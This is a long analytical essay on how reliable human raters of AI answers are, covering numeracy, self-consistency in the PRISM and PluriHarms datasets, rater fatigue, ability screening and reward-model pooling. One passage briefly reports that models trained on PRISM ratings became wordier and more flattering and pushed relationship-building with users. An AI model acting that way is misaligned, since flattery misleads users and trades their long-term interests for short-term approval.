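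Most pairs of AI answers contain few or no figures. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5% of a rater's comparisons depend on understanding a number. In these, a numerate rater chooses in line with their considered preference 90% of the time, and a less numerate rater 60% of the time. In all other comparisons, both do so 75% of the time. Overall, the numerate rater would choose in line with their considered preference 75.8% of the time, and the less numerate rater 74.3%. This difference would be hard to see in the full dataset, but it could matter a great deal for a model that gives advice on medical risks or loans.

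The health studies also suggest that the form of the question matters. Choosing the better of two texts does not require a rater to turn a preference into a probability or a number of years, so it is more like marking a line than playing the standard gamble. The less numerate women in Woloshin and colleagues' study did very well at marking a line. A rater may still misread a statistic in one of the answers, but would have no trouble expressing a preference.

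Numeracy may predict more than this, since *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples* describes it as one of the strongest general predictors of good judgment, including in tasks without numbers. If numerate people are more careful thinkers, they should also be better at spotting an unsupported claim or a gap in an argument. Sinayev and Peters' findings weigh against this explanation, because the ability to calculate predicted good decisions and checking one's intuitions added no predictive power. However, most of their outcomes involved numbers, which favored calculation.

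The conjunction fallacy is a largely verbal error in which people judge two claims together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known example, people read a description of Linda that makes her sound like a feminist, then judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail makes the statement more convincing but less likely to be true. Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014) tested 213 Swedes for such errors in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*. Numerate people made slightly fewer of them, but the errors were common at every level of numeracy. An AI answer with a lot of plausible but unsupported detail may well appeal to raters in the same way, and high numeracy would offer little protection.

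Numeracy made more difference to how well people judged their own knowledge. In the same study, the more numerate participants were on average exactly as confident as their accuracy justified, while the less numerate were overconfident. This could matter when raters report how strongly they prefer an answer or how sure they are of it, because a less numerate rater might choose just as well but overstate the preference.

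There is little reason to expect numeracy to help with questions of tone, warmth or fairness. The decisions it improved in these studies usually had a correct answer, or at least an option that the person would have recognised as better. The decision closest to a pure question of values was the gift to a classmate in Chile, which mathematics scores did not clearly predict.

Practice may be a better predictor than general ability of how well people state their preferences. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket, but not in the experiment. Similarly, someone who reads computer code every day might judge code reliably and poetry poorly, whatever their numeracy score.

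## How consistent are the people who rate AI outputs?

Patients, students and supermarket customers differ in how consistently they choose, but rating AI answers is a different task. The most detailed study of consistency in that task is by Ghafouri and colleagues, who reanalysed two public datasets. They concluded that raters routinely contradict themselves, that this biases judgments of harm, and that no personal trait they examined predicts who will do so, but the data support much weaker conclusions, mainly because several of the measures treat real differences between answers or requests as contradictions. If the conclusion about traits were right, developers would have little reason to expect a short test to pick out reliable raters.

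### The two datasets

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first dataset. Participants were asked to hold six conversations each with AI models: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. A participant typed an opening message, received replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which the participant never saw. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two replies to each further message, and the participant rated both. PRISM contains 68,371 ratings.

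Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built the second dataset, *PLURIHARMS*, from possible requests to an AI assistant. For each of 5,692 starting requests, a language model wrote 11 versions ranging from harmless to plainly dangerous. Li and colleagues kept 150 of these versions, mostly from the middle of the range, with at most two from any one starting request. After excluding eight people who failed an attention check, they had ratings from 100 Americans. Each person rated all 150 requests on a scale from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful and accurate answer from an assistant would be. The average ratings rose with the intended level of harm (a correlation of 0.59).

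Neither dataset was designed to test consistency, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, using software that measures how close two texts are in meaning. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences.

### Contradictions and preferences

By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.91%) were inconsistent. But Ghafouri and colleagues also report a much larger pool of pairs from the same dataset, in which 24,138 of 43,933 (54.94%) were inconsistent under the same thresholds for similarity and score difference.

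The larger pool contains about 31 pairs for each of its 1,396 raters. Hardly anyone would type the same message often enough to produce that many. Four replies to one opening message can be paired in six ways, so a rater who has six conversations produces up to 36 pairs, or slightly fewer when a model fails to reply. The larger pool therefore almost certainly consists of different models' replies to the same message. A rater who gives one reply 80 and another 40 is expressing a preference, which is what PRISM's raters were asked to do.

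This matters for the claim that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs. That figure fits the larger pool much better than the smaller one, as does the average score difference of 23.7 points that Ghafouri and colleagues report. If 80% of pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by at least 59 points on average to produce that average. But the average difference was only 35 points in the 44 clearest cases of inconsistency.

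The smaller count is therefore the better guide, and it is fairly reassuring because raters scored nearly identical items within 15 points of each other about 80% of the time. Even in this count, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had replies that matched word for word.

The PluriHarms figure, 240 inconsistent pairs out of 673, has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of requests, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the seven are the same request in different words, but that the requests in the other four differ in harm. In one of those four, the first request concerns how a school records and shares grades, and the second concerns what personal details it keeps about its pupils. A rater who scores the second much higher is responding to a real difference.

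At least 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies were of this kind, with scores more than 15 points apart in the direction that Ghafouri and colleagues themselves expected. (This uses the definitions in their appendix. Those in the main text cannot be right, because they would put 255 pairs between 16 and 30 points apart, when only 240 pairs differ by 15 points or more.)

### The same reply, scored twice

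The 44 clearest cases are pairs in PRISM where the message, the reply and the model were all identical, yet the rater's scores differed by 15 to 90 points. The greeting that one person scored at 10, 50 and 100 is among them. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and sorted them as follows:

- 25 were non-attitudes, where they could see no basis for a preference.
- 14 were constructed preferences, where a person could reasonably judge the reply in more than one way.
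- 4 were measurement artefacts, meaning that the rater seemed to have misread the reply or misused the scale. In one, the model merely repeated the user's message, and the rater scored this at 47 once and at 1 the other time.
- 1 was a genuine but unsettled preference, about whether an AI should agree with a political statement.

Ghafouri and colleagues classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They take this pattern as support for their categories, but it mostly follows from their sorting method, since they called a case a non-attitude largely because they could not imagine anyone having a preference about such content.

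The 44 cases also can't show how common such contradictions are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for their conflicting scores and did not report how many identical replies received similar scores. The cases can't show that raters are worse at judging values than greetings either. Models are much more likely to give identical replies to "Hello" than to a message about abortion, so a search for identical replies will mostly find small talk.

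These ratings may also not have come from different occasions. In one case, a user thanked the model for its "very helpful advice", and the model replied that it was happy to have given tips on investing. The same person is unlikely to have sent this message in two conversations and got exactly the same reply. More probably, the model produced the same text twice in one turn, and the rater scored both copies on one screen, giving one 100 and the other 50.

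Of the nine PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues print, four include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale. A rater who notices that two replies are identical might score one carefully and put the other in the middle without much thought. The difference between the scores would then be weak evidence about whether the rater had a preference. This cannot explain every case, since one rater scored the same accurate answer about geocaching 89 and 15.

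### The same request in other words

The three pairs of reworded requests in PluriHarms are better evidence of inconsistency. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

| Subject of the request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
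| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Tampering with a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

More than a fifth of raters changed their scores for the app a great deal, but the averages hardly differ because the changes went in both directions. Such changes would do little harm to a reward model trained on many ratings. But the reactor scores mostly moved in the same direction, so collecting more ratings would not remove the shift.

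The two reactor requests may not be equivalent. One was for ways to override the reactor's controls and ignore its alarms. The other was for ways to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, which a rater who knows little about reactors could mistake for an engineering question. That mistake would be a failure of competence, but one caused by missing knowledge rather than by an absent or unstable preference. The two questions about the app also differ slightly, since only the first rules out exploiting the weaknesses.

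Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. The way Li and colleagues made the dataset adds to the doubt about whether they were. Two requests on the same narrow subject may well be two versions of one starting request, and the language model wrote those versions to differ in harm.

Raters did reasonably well on the four pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues expected to differ. They rated the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher in only 7.9% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey of 15 people. Two of them (about 13%) changed at least one score by 15 points or more when the wording changed.

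### A ratio for inconsistency

To compare raters across the whole of PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a measure that did not depend on a few similar pairs. They sorted the requests into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater *a* and theme *t*:

Inconsistency(a, t) = Var(a's ratings within theme t) / E[Var(a's ratings of random requests)]

The ratio is the variance of a rater's scores for requests on a theme, divided by the average variance of equally large sets drawn at random from all of that rater's scores. Dividing by this average adjusts for some people using the whole scale and others only part of it. The calculation includes only themes in which the rater scored at least five requests. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

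Comparing how much a rater's scores vary within a theme with how much they vary overall would make sense if all the requests on a theme were equally harmful, but Li and colleagues deliberately included requests at different levels of harm. Suppose that five requests about fraud range from harmless to dangerous, as do five about privacy. A careful rater scores each set at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Her scores vary as much within a theme as they do overall, so her ratio is close to 1, and she appears to have no real preferences. Another rater gives 80 to everything about fraud and 20 to everything about privacy. His ratio is 0, the best possible, although he may have looked only at the topic. Raters can therefore get better ratios by judging the subject and ignoring what the user is asking for.

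Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median ratio and found that the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average. Across all raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −.65. They concluded that inconsistency makes judgments more permissive and is not random noise.

The correlation is strong, but it may reflect two ways of judging rather than inconsistency. A rater who gives a high score to any request on a dangerous subject will have a high average and a low ratio, while one who saves high scores for the worst requests on each subject will have a lower average and a higher ratio. Whatever the explanation, removing raters with high ratios would make the dataset stricter, and so change whose view of harm it represents.

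### How many labels change?

According to the study's summary, filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. This figure comes from a simulation in which Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at random for each request and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. They did this with all raters, with only the more consistent half, and with only the less consistent half.

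Keeping only the consistent half of the raters changed 17 of 150 verdicts, or 11.3%, compared with the result for all raters. Keeping only the inconsistent half changed 11. The published 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%, but nobody would apply both filters at once.

Filtering also moves the average rating by less than the summary suggests. The 13.19 points are the difference between the two halves. The average for all raters lies midway between them, so removing the less consistent half raises the average by about 6.6 points.

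This filter discards half of the raters, rather than just a few unreliable ones. Discarding a random half would probably change some verdicts too, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many verdicts random removal would change, so it is hard to say how many of the 17 changes are related to consistency. They also leave open whether filtering would lead to a better reward model.

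### Which traits did they test?

If some measurable trait predicted the inconsistency ratio, developers could test for it before hiring. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for one in a statistical model of 97 PluriHarms raters, with 2,216 combinations of rater and theme. The model included:

- age, sex, race, sexual orientation, education and income
- political views and the importance of religion
- use of social media and experience of abuse online
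- three combined psychological scores, based on questionnaires about values, morals, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI.

No trait was a statistically significant predictor. Sex came closest, with women's ratios 0.044 higher (P < 0.1). The estimate for education was 0.008 with a standard error of 0.009, so people with more education were no more consistent by this measure. Ghafouri and colleagues report a similar result for PRISM. They conclude that inconsistency is not a stable trait that developers could predict, and that the absence of moderate or large effects "rules out simple screening strategies".

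The list contains no test of numeracy, reasoning or knowledge. Familiarity with AI came from a questionnaire, and the model included it only as part of the combined scores. During recruitment, Li and colleagues asked two questions to check that applicants could read English well, but all 202 passed, so the answers could not distinguish between raters. Since education is only a rough guide to numeracy, the result gives no direct evidence on whether numeracy predicts consistency.

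With 97 raters, the model could also miss effects of a useful size. It would detect a true correlation of 0.2 between a trait and the ratio only about half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of sex, for example, runs from roughly zero to 0.09, which is about one standard deviation of the differences between raters. The study makes very large effects unlikely for most of the listed traits, but it does not rule out moderate ones.

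The model also shows how much of the variation in the ratio belongs to the raters:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between raters | 0.008 | 11% |
| Differences between themes | 0.036 | 51% |
| Everything else, including how a given rater handles a given theme | 0.026 | 37% |

The 11% share doesn't rule out inconsistency being a personal trait, because it refers to a rater's ratio on a single theme. Each rater has ratios for about 23 themes, and averaging them removes most of the variation that is specific to one theme. A rough calculation from these variances puts the reliability of a rater's average at 0.88, where 1 would mean no measurement error. This is probably too high, because one request can belong to several themes. Still, it suggests that raters differ in their overall consistency, at least within a single sitting. None of the traits in the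 model accounted for much of this difference.

More fundamentally, the ratio may not measure competence at all. If numerate people pay closer attention to what each request asks for, their ratios could be higher than other people's, and numeracy would then seem to predict inconsistency. A convincing study would need both a numeracy test and a better measure of consistency, such as whether raters answer the same question the same way on different days.

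### Repeating the question

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant and the other did not. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%).

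This matches the careful but wavering rater from the earlier example, who picks the answer she favours 80% of the time. The comparison is approximate because participants could also rate the answers about the same, so some changes were probably not reversals. Even so, 68% is not high for people judging answers to their own questions.

Raters agreed with their own earlier choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". We would expect this gap if the choices contain real but weak preferences, but there were so few comparisons that it could be due to chance (P of about 0.2). The researchers then tested their reward model only on the stronger preferences.

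Raters can be much more stable when the task is more concrete. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were, and their judgments hardly changed when they saw the same pair again after a long delay and in reverse order. Different raters often disagreed with each other, however. Agreement between raters was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. These raters seem to have had stable but different ideas of what makes two texts mean the same thing.

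Rewording the instructions also seems to do limited harm when the raters are experienced. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) hired ten freelancers and gave them differently worded versions of the same instructions. Their agreement was 0.80 on a similar scale, about 0.07 lower than it would have been without the rewording. Since the freelancers were chosen for their high success rates, the result may not apply to a typical crowd of raters.

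Another test of whether ratings reflect a stable preference is whether they predict the same person's other ratings. Li and colleagues gave a language model 100 ratings from one PluriHarms participant and asked it to predict that person's other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it saw everyone's average ratings instead. Part of the improvement may come from learning whether a person tends to use high or low numbers. But if most ratings were arbitrary, a person's own ratings would not help this much.

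The longest gap between ratings is two years, in *PRISM-X*, for which Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 PRISM participants. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. Two of the models had been further trained on the old PRISM ratings, one on everyone's pooled ratings and one with an adjustment for each individual. Participants preferred both to a standard model and to a model given only a written description of the participant. The old ratings must therefore have contained information about what these people would like two years later, even if some of them had used the slider carelessly.

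The individual adjustment added little, which suggests that much of this information reflected shared tastes. Participants might reject some of these tastes on reflection. Like the rater who always prefers the longer answer, they can hold a preference consistently without having thought it through. The models trained on PRISM gave wordier and more flattering answers and did more to build a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these qualities in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues worry about their long-term effects.

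### Tired and distressed raters

Even a competent rater may judge badly at the end of a long shift. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that sustained strain can change a rater's emotional state, attention and self-control, and that the recorded choices then partly reflect working conditions.

The effect depends on what strain does to a person. If tired raters become careless, their choices move towards 50-50. In the Bradley-Terry model this amounts to a lower β, and more ratings can make up for some of the lost information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are more concerned that strain changes what people like. They write the probability of choosing answer A over answer B in state *s* as:

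P(A over B in state s) = σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

The reward *r* now depends on the rater's state *s* as well as on the answer. A standard reward model has no information about *s*, so it learns from the average of these probabilities over all the states in the data.

Suppose rested raters are equally likely to choose a measured answer and a warmly reassuring one, but distressed raters choose the reassuring answer 70% of the time. If half of the ratings come from distressed raters, the reassuring answer wins 60% of comparisons. The reward model will score it higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.4, even though rested raters prefer neither. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal the problem either, since raters under the same conditions may shift in the same direction.

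Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis, with five predictions and a plan for a pilot study but no data yet. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who review harmful content, with much less from people who compare ordinary AI answers. The two groups may overlap, because contractors can move workers between the two tasks. Public datasets often record when a rating took place, but rarely what the person had reviewed beforehand, how long they had been working or whether they had taken a break.

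If the hypothesis is right, a numeracy test before hiring would miss this source of error. A repeat test would detect it only if the rater was in a different state for each rating, such as at the start and end of a shift.

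## Can tests of ability identify good raters in advance?

A test before hiring could pick out people who do better work on average, though it cannot detect fatigue that sets in later. Researchers have tried this with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. They tested attention, memory, vocabulary and reasoning rather than numeracy, and the workers' tasks did not include choosing the better of two AI answers. Test scores often predicted how well workers did on tasks with a correct answer, but the evidence is weaker for tasks that call for judgment.

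### Tests of attention and memory

Goncalves, Feldman and colleagues, in *Task Routing and Assignment in Crowdsourcing based on Cognitive Abilities* (2017), gave 24 people eight timed tests in a laboratory. Half the tests were visual, such as finding hidden figures, and half were verbal, such as unscrambling words. The same people did eight tasks typical of crowd work, such as judging which of two buildings was taller, classifying birds, correcting sentences and deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative. The correlation between people's average test scores and their average task scores was 0.89.

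This is remarkably high, but it overstates how well the tests would work for choosing new people. Goncalves and colleagues also built statistical models to predict each person's score on each task. The predictions correlated with actual scores at 0.76 on average when the researchers tested the models on the same people whose results they had used to build them. The correlation fell to 0.35 when they predicted each person's scores with a model based only on the other 23. None of the participants was a native English speaker, and the verbal tests and several of the tasks required good English, so the relationship may partly reflect how well people knew the language.

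In a later online experiment with 102 workers, the correlation between test and task scores was 0.47. Hettiachchi, Van Berkel and colleagues (2020), in *CrowdCog*, then used such tests to allocate work as it came in. Their study involved 574 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for crowd work. The five short tests each paid 20 cents. In one, the word "blue" might appear in green letters, and the worker had to respond to the colour, not the word. In another, workers saw a series of letters and indicated whether each matched the one three places earlier. The system used the results to predict a worker's accuracy on four tasks, then randomly assigned one of the tasks for which predicted accuracy exceeded a modest threshold.

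Hettiachchi and colleagues compared these workers with others who chose their own tasks. Another group also chose their own tasks, but included only workers who had completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks with an approval rate of 95% or more.

| Task | No selection | Assigned by test scores | Selected by approval history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of a sentence | 58.3% | 82.9% | 82.4% |
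| Counting infected blood cells | 57.8% | 72.9% | 71.7% |
| Identifying items in a painting | 65.0% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| Transcribing old handwriting | 69.5% | 70.3% | 84.7% |

Assignment by test scores raised average accuracy by 0.8 to 24.6 percentage points, and the overall improvement was statistically significant. However, workers assigned this way did not differ significantly in accuracy from workers selected by approval history, which requires no testing. The tests would therefore be most useful for new workers, who have no approval history.

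Some of the improvement may also have come from persistence rather than ability. Of the 239 workers who started in the test-based group, only 63 received a task. Most of the others (156 of 176) took two tests and did not return. Of those who completed all five tests, 72% received at least one task. The workers who stayed may have been more conscientious than the average worker in the unselected group, who faced no such hurdle.

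Three answers per question from assigned workers were more accurate than nine from unselected workers, and the total cost was almost the same ($48.31 including testing, compared with $49.14). Testing made up about two-thirds of the $48.31, so a platform that used the same scores for many tasks could save much more.

### Judging relevance and truth

Comparing AI answers depends heavily on reading, so a vocabulary test might be more useful than a memory test. Samimi, Ravana and colleagues, in *Effects of objective and subjective competence*, asked crowd workers whether web documents were relevant to a search topic, and gave them ten vocabulary questions with each batch of four documents. They discarded batches with three or fewer correct vocabulary answers, which is close to what guessing would produce. In the rest, workers with nine or ten correct answers agreed with an expert assessor 76%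 of the time, compared with 62% for those with lower scores. The correlation between vocabulary score and agreement was 0.32. Some workers completed several batches, and they counted each batch separately, so this result is less certain than its significance test implies.

Expert assessors agree with each other on only about 70 to 80% of such judgments, so the workers with good vocabularies did about as well as another expert might. Asking workers how much they knew was a poor substitute for testing them. Those who claimed the most knowledge of a topic were right 60% of the time, compared with 66% for those who claimed the least.

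The difference between the groups also mattered less when Samimi and colleagues combined several workers' judgments by majority vote and used them to rank search engines. When they scored long lists of search results, the ranking correlated with the official one at 0.90 for workers with high vocabulary scores and 0.86 for the others. The gap was wider when they scored only the first ten results (0.85 and 0.73).

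Fact-checking is closer to what raters do when they compare AI answers for accuracy. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, recruited 1,128 Americans to judge news articles that Facebook had flagged for checking. Each person read the headlines and opening lines of 20 articles from a set of 207. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. People who did better on cognitive reflection tests, which use problems like the bat and ball, agreed more with the professionals, as did people who knew more about politics.

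People who preferred the Democratic Party also agreed more with the fact-checkers, which makes the other two results harder to interpret. Democrats may have judged the articles more accurately, or they may have shared more of the fact-checkers' assumptions. The fact-checkers sometimes disagreed with each other, too. The average correlation between their ratings was 0.62, and it was lower for political articles (0.56) than for others (0.69).

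Allen and colleagues also found that a small group could do well without being selected for ability. The average rating from 12 people, with both political sides equally represented, correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.57, which was not significantly below 0.62. These people did not know who had published the articles. However, averaging would not remove a mistake that most of them share.

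### Traits that did not predict good work

The main evidence against choosing raters by their traits comes from Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They recruited 165 American crowd workers and randomly assigned each to one of 15 sets of instructions for classifying political texts, such as deciding whether a passage treated climate change as a security threat. Each worker classified 20 texts, and the researchers, who are doctoral students in political science, compared the workers' answers with their own.

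The table shows how much each trait changed a worker's agreement with the three researchers, in percentage points.

| Trait | On its own | After adjusting for the task and other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a political knowledge question correctly | +6.3 | +2.0 |
| Followed the news at least a few times a week | +6.3 | +1.8 |
| Had a university degree | +5.1 | +3.3 |
| Spent ten more minutes on the survey | −2.6 | +0.3 |

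The results for news and education were statistically significant before the adjustment but not after it. Because each task had only about 11 workers, some of the better-informed workers had probably received easier tasks by chance. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the quality of the work depends mainly on the text and instructions, and much less on the worker.

This conclusion is too strong for the data. The adjusted estimate for a degree is compatible with anything from about 5 points worse to 11 points better. The study measured political knowledge with a single question, and total survey time is a crude guide to attention because slow workers may be careful or distracted. Nakamura and colleagues also admitted only native English speakers who had approval rates of at least 95% and passed attention checks, which excluded many of the least reliable workers before the comparison began.

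Agreement with the three researchers was also an imprecise measure of quality, because they disagreed with each other on 108 of the 280 texts in the 14 main tasks. Even a worker who always gave the majority answer would have scored only 87%, while one who guessed at random would have scored about 50%. Workers averaged 65%.

Nakamura and colleagues' other results suggest that it does matter who does the work. They gave the same instructions to 13 language models, and in 11 of the 14 tasks the models on average agreed with the researchers more closely than the crowd workers did. There is good evidence that the task matters too. Workers disagreed most about the texts that had divided the researchers, and in one task clearer instructions substantially reduced disagreement among workers.

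### When there is no correct answer

Ability tests seem to predict rater quality best when each answer is right or wrong, as in counting cells. The correlation was lower for judging relevance, where experts partly disagree, and the traits in the political study had no clear effect. This comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different tests as well as different tasks.

To predict performance, a test has to measure a skill that the task requires. It is not enough for the task to have a correct answer. In the laboratory study by Goncalves and colleagues, performance was hardest to predict in proofreading and judging the height of buildings, although both have correct answers. Performance in judging sentiment was among the easiest to predict, perhaps because the task depended on English. Some of the sentences were sarcastic or used slang, such as calling an album "so sick", so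 people with a good command of the language would have an advantage.

When two AI answers are both acceptable, however, a test of ability cannot predict which one a rater ought to choose. Suppose two replies to a grieving user are both kind and accurate, but one is brief and the other is longer and more personal. A rater with an excellent memory and vocabulary may prefer either, and neither an expert nor a majority of other raters can supply that rater's own considered preference. A test might still predict whether the rater reads both replies properly or makes the same choice next week.

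Hettiachchi and colleagues wanted general tests partly because many crowd tasks have no known answers with which to check workers. But developers need some measure of good work to find out whether a general test works. They could use pairs in which one answer contains a planted error that almost any rater would care about. A test that predicted who notices these errors would be useful for factual comparisons, but its value for questions of style would remain unknown.

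### Where numeracy should matter

No published study appears to have given a numeracy test to people who compare AI answers and then checked whether the scores predicted the quality of their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues did not include numeracy among the traits they examined in the PluriHarms raters. Researchers often screen preference data for simpler problems. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, excluded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Such checks can catch raters who are not reading, but they can miss raters who read everything and still misunderstand a percentage.

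If numeracy predicts competence, the effect should be largest when a rater has to understand a number to see which answer is better. For example, suppose a user has tested positive for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The test detects every case but also gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. One AI answer puts the user's chance of having the disease at 95%, and the other at about 2%. The second is right, because testing 1,000 people would produce about 50 false positives and one true positive. The first answer will look more natural to many raters, but a rater who wants accurate medical advice and picks that answer has not followed their considered preference.

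Similar errors are possible in finance. An investment that falls by 50% and then rises by 50% has lost a quarter of its value, but an answer that says it has recovered may sound convincing. Numeracy should also help raters judge explanations of statistics and quantitative claims about subjects like crime or economic growth, where an answer can quote a correct figure but draw the wrong conclusion from it.

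It should matter least for tone, as in the replies to the grieving user. Many comparisons fall in between. For example, a rater comparing two travel plans may need to notice that one exceeds the budget, but may care more about which trip sounds enjoyable. A useful study would therefore report results separately for each kind of question.

### Why small studies miss real effects

Such a study would also have to be fairly large. Suppose researchers test raters' numeracy and measure their consistency by asking each of them to repeat 20 comparisons. A rater who gives the same answer 80% of the time in the long run will rarely score exactly 80% on 20 items. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance deviation, is:

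√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.089

If raters' true rates of agreement with themselves have a standard deviation of 0.10, real differences contribute a variance of 0.010 to the observed scores, and chance contributes about 0.008. Only 56% of the variance in the scores then reflects real differences between raters. This multiplies any correlation with numeracy by √0.56, or about 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.22.

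With 97 raters, the number in Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis of traits, researchers would find a statistically significant correlation a little under 60% of the time if the true correlation were this size. Errors in the numeracy test would lower that rate. If the test's reliability were 0.7, the expected correlation would fall to 0.19, and researchers would detect it only about 45% of the time. The study of political texts had a similar weakness, since each worker classified only 20 texts.

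If the numeracy test were perfectly reliable, researchers could raise the chance of detection to about 80% by recruiting 155 raters, or by keeping the 97 and having each repeat 100 comparisons. Very small studies also tend to overestimate the correlations they detect. With 24 people, for example, an observed correlation must exceed 0.40 to be statistically significant, even if the true correlation is 0.30.

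A correlation that researchers can detect reliably may still be of limited use for hiring. If numeracy and true consistency correlated at 0.30, about 60% of the raters in the top half for numeracy would also be in the top half for consistency, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A developer who hired only the more numerate half would still hire many inconsistent raters and reject many consistent ones.

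## What happens to a reward model that ignores differences in competence?

Since no test reliably identifies good raters in advance, developers usually pool everyone's choices. A standard reward model learns from the pooled win probability, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines as the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other, averaged over all raters. Pooling does little harm when raters want the same thing and differ only in how carefully they choose, but it can do a lot of harm when they want different things or when their errors favour a particular kind of answer.

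### Pooling two groups of raters

Suppose half of the raters have β = 2 and the other half have β = 0.5, and the rewards of answers A and B differ by 1. If both groups prefer A, the first group picks it 88% of the time and the second 62%, so A wins about 75% of all comparisons. A reward model that assumes β = 1 for everyone will estimate the gap at 1.11, close to the true value, and will rank the answers correctly.

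However, the reward model underestimates large gaps. If the true gap is 4, A wins 94% of comparisons and the estimate is only 2.76. The careful group already chooses A nearly every time, so its choices barely change as the gap grows. The reward model therefore understates how much better an excellent answer is than a bad one, relative to its estimates of small differences.

Now suppose the two groups are the same size, but the β = 2 group prefers A by 1 and the β = 0.5 group prefers B by 1. The first group picks A 88% of the time and the second 38%, so A wins 63% of comparisons and the reward model scores it 0.53 higher than B. Giving each person's preference equal weight would produce a tie. Counting each rater's choices equally therefore favours the more decisive group. The less decisive raters would have to outnumber the others by just over three to one to produce a tie.

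This advantage does not always reward careful reading, because a rater can be perfectly decisive by always choosing the longer answer.

### When random error looks like a value

In the first example, an analyst who looked only at the β = 0.5 group might conclude that its members cared little about the difference between A and B. Economists have had the same problem when measuring attitudes to risk. Several studies, including Benjamin and colleagues' study of Chilean pupils, had found that people with lower cognitive ability avoid risk more. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, suspected that the tests had counted random choices as caution.

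Andersson and colleagues invited a random sample of Danish adults to paid online experiments. A total of 2,334 people completed the first experiment in May 2008, and 1,396 of them completed the second in June 2009. Andersson and colleagues left out anyone who had chosen the same side every time, and analysed the choices of 1,756 people from the first experiment and 1,142 from the second.

Each experiment had a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, both decided by a coin toss. In the first list, the safer lottery always paid 30 or 50 Danish kroner. The riskier one paid 5 or 60 kroner in the first row, and its higher prize rose to 220 kroner by the last. Someone who cares only about average winnings would choose the safer lottery in the first two rows and the riskier one in the other eight.

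Suppose this person chooses at random in a fraction *e* of the rows. Random choice could make any of her two safe choices risky or any of her eight risky choices safe, so her expected number of safe choices rises from 2 to 2 + 3*e*. If *e* is 0.4, she makes 3.2 safe choices on average and looks more cautious than she is.

In the second list, the riskier lottery improved more slowly, so the same person would make five safe choices and her errors would cancel out. But most people are somewhat cautious. Someone who would make seven safe choices without errors makes 7 − 2*e* with them, or 6.2 if *e* is 0.4, so he looks less cautious than he is. In both lists, random errors pull the count towards five, the middle of the range.

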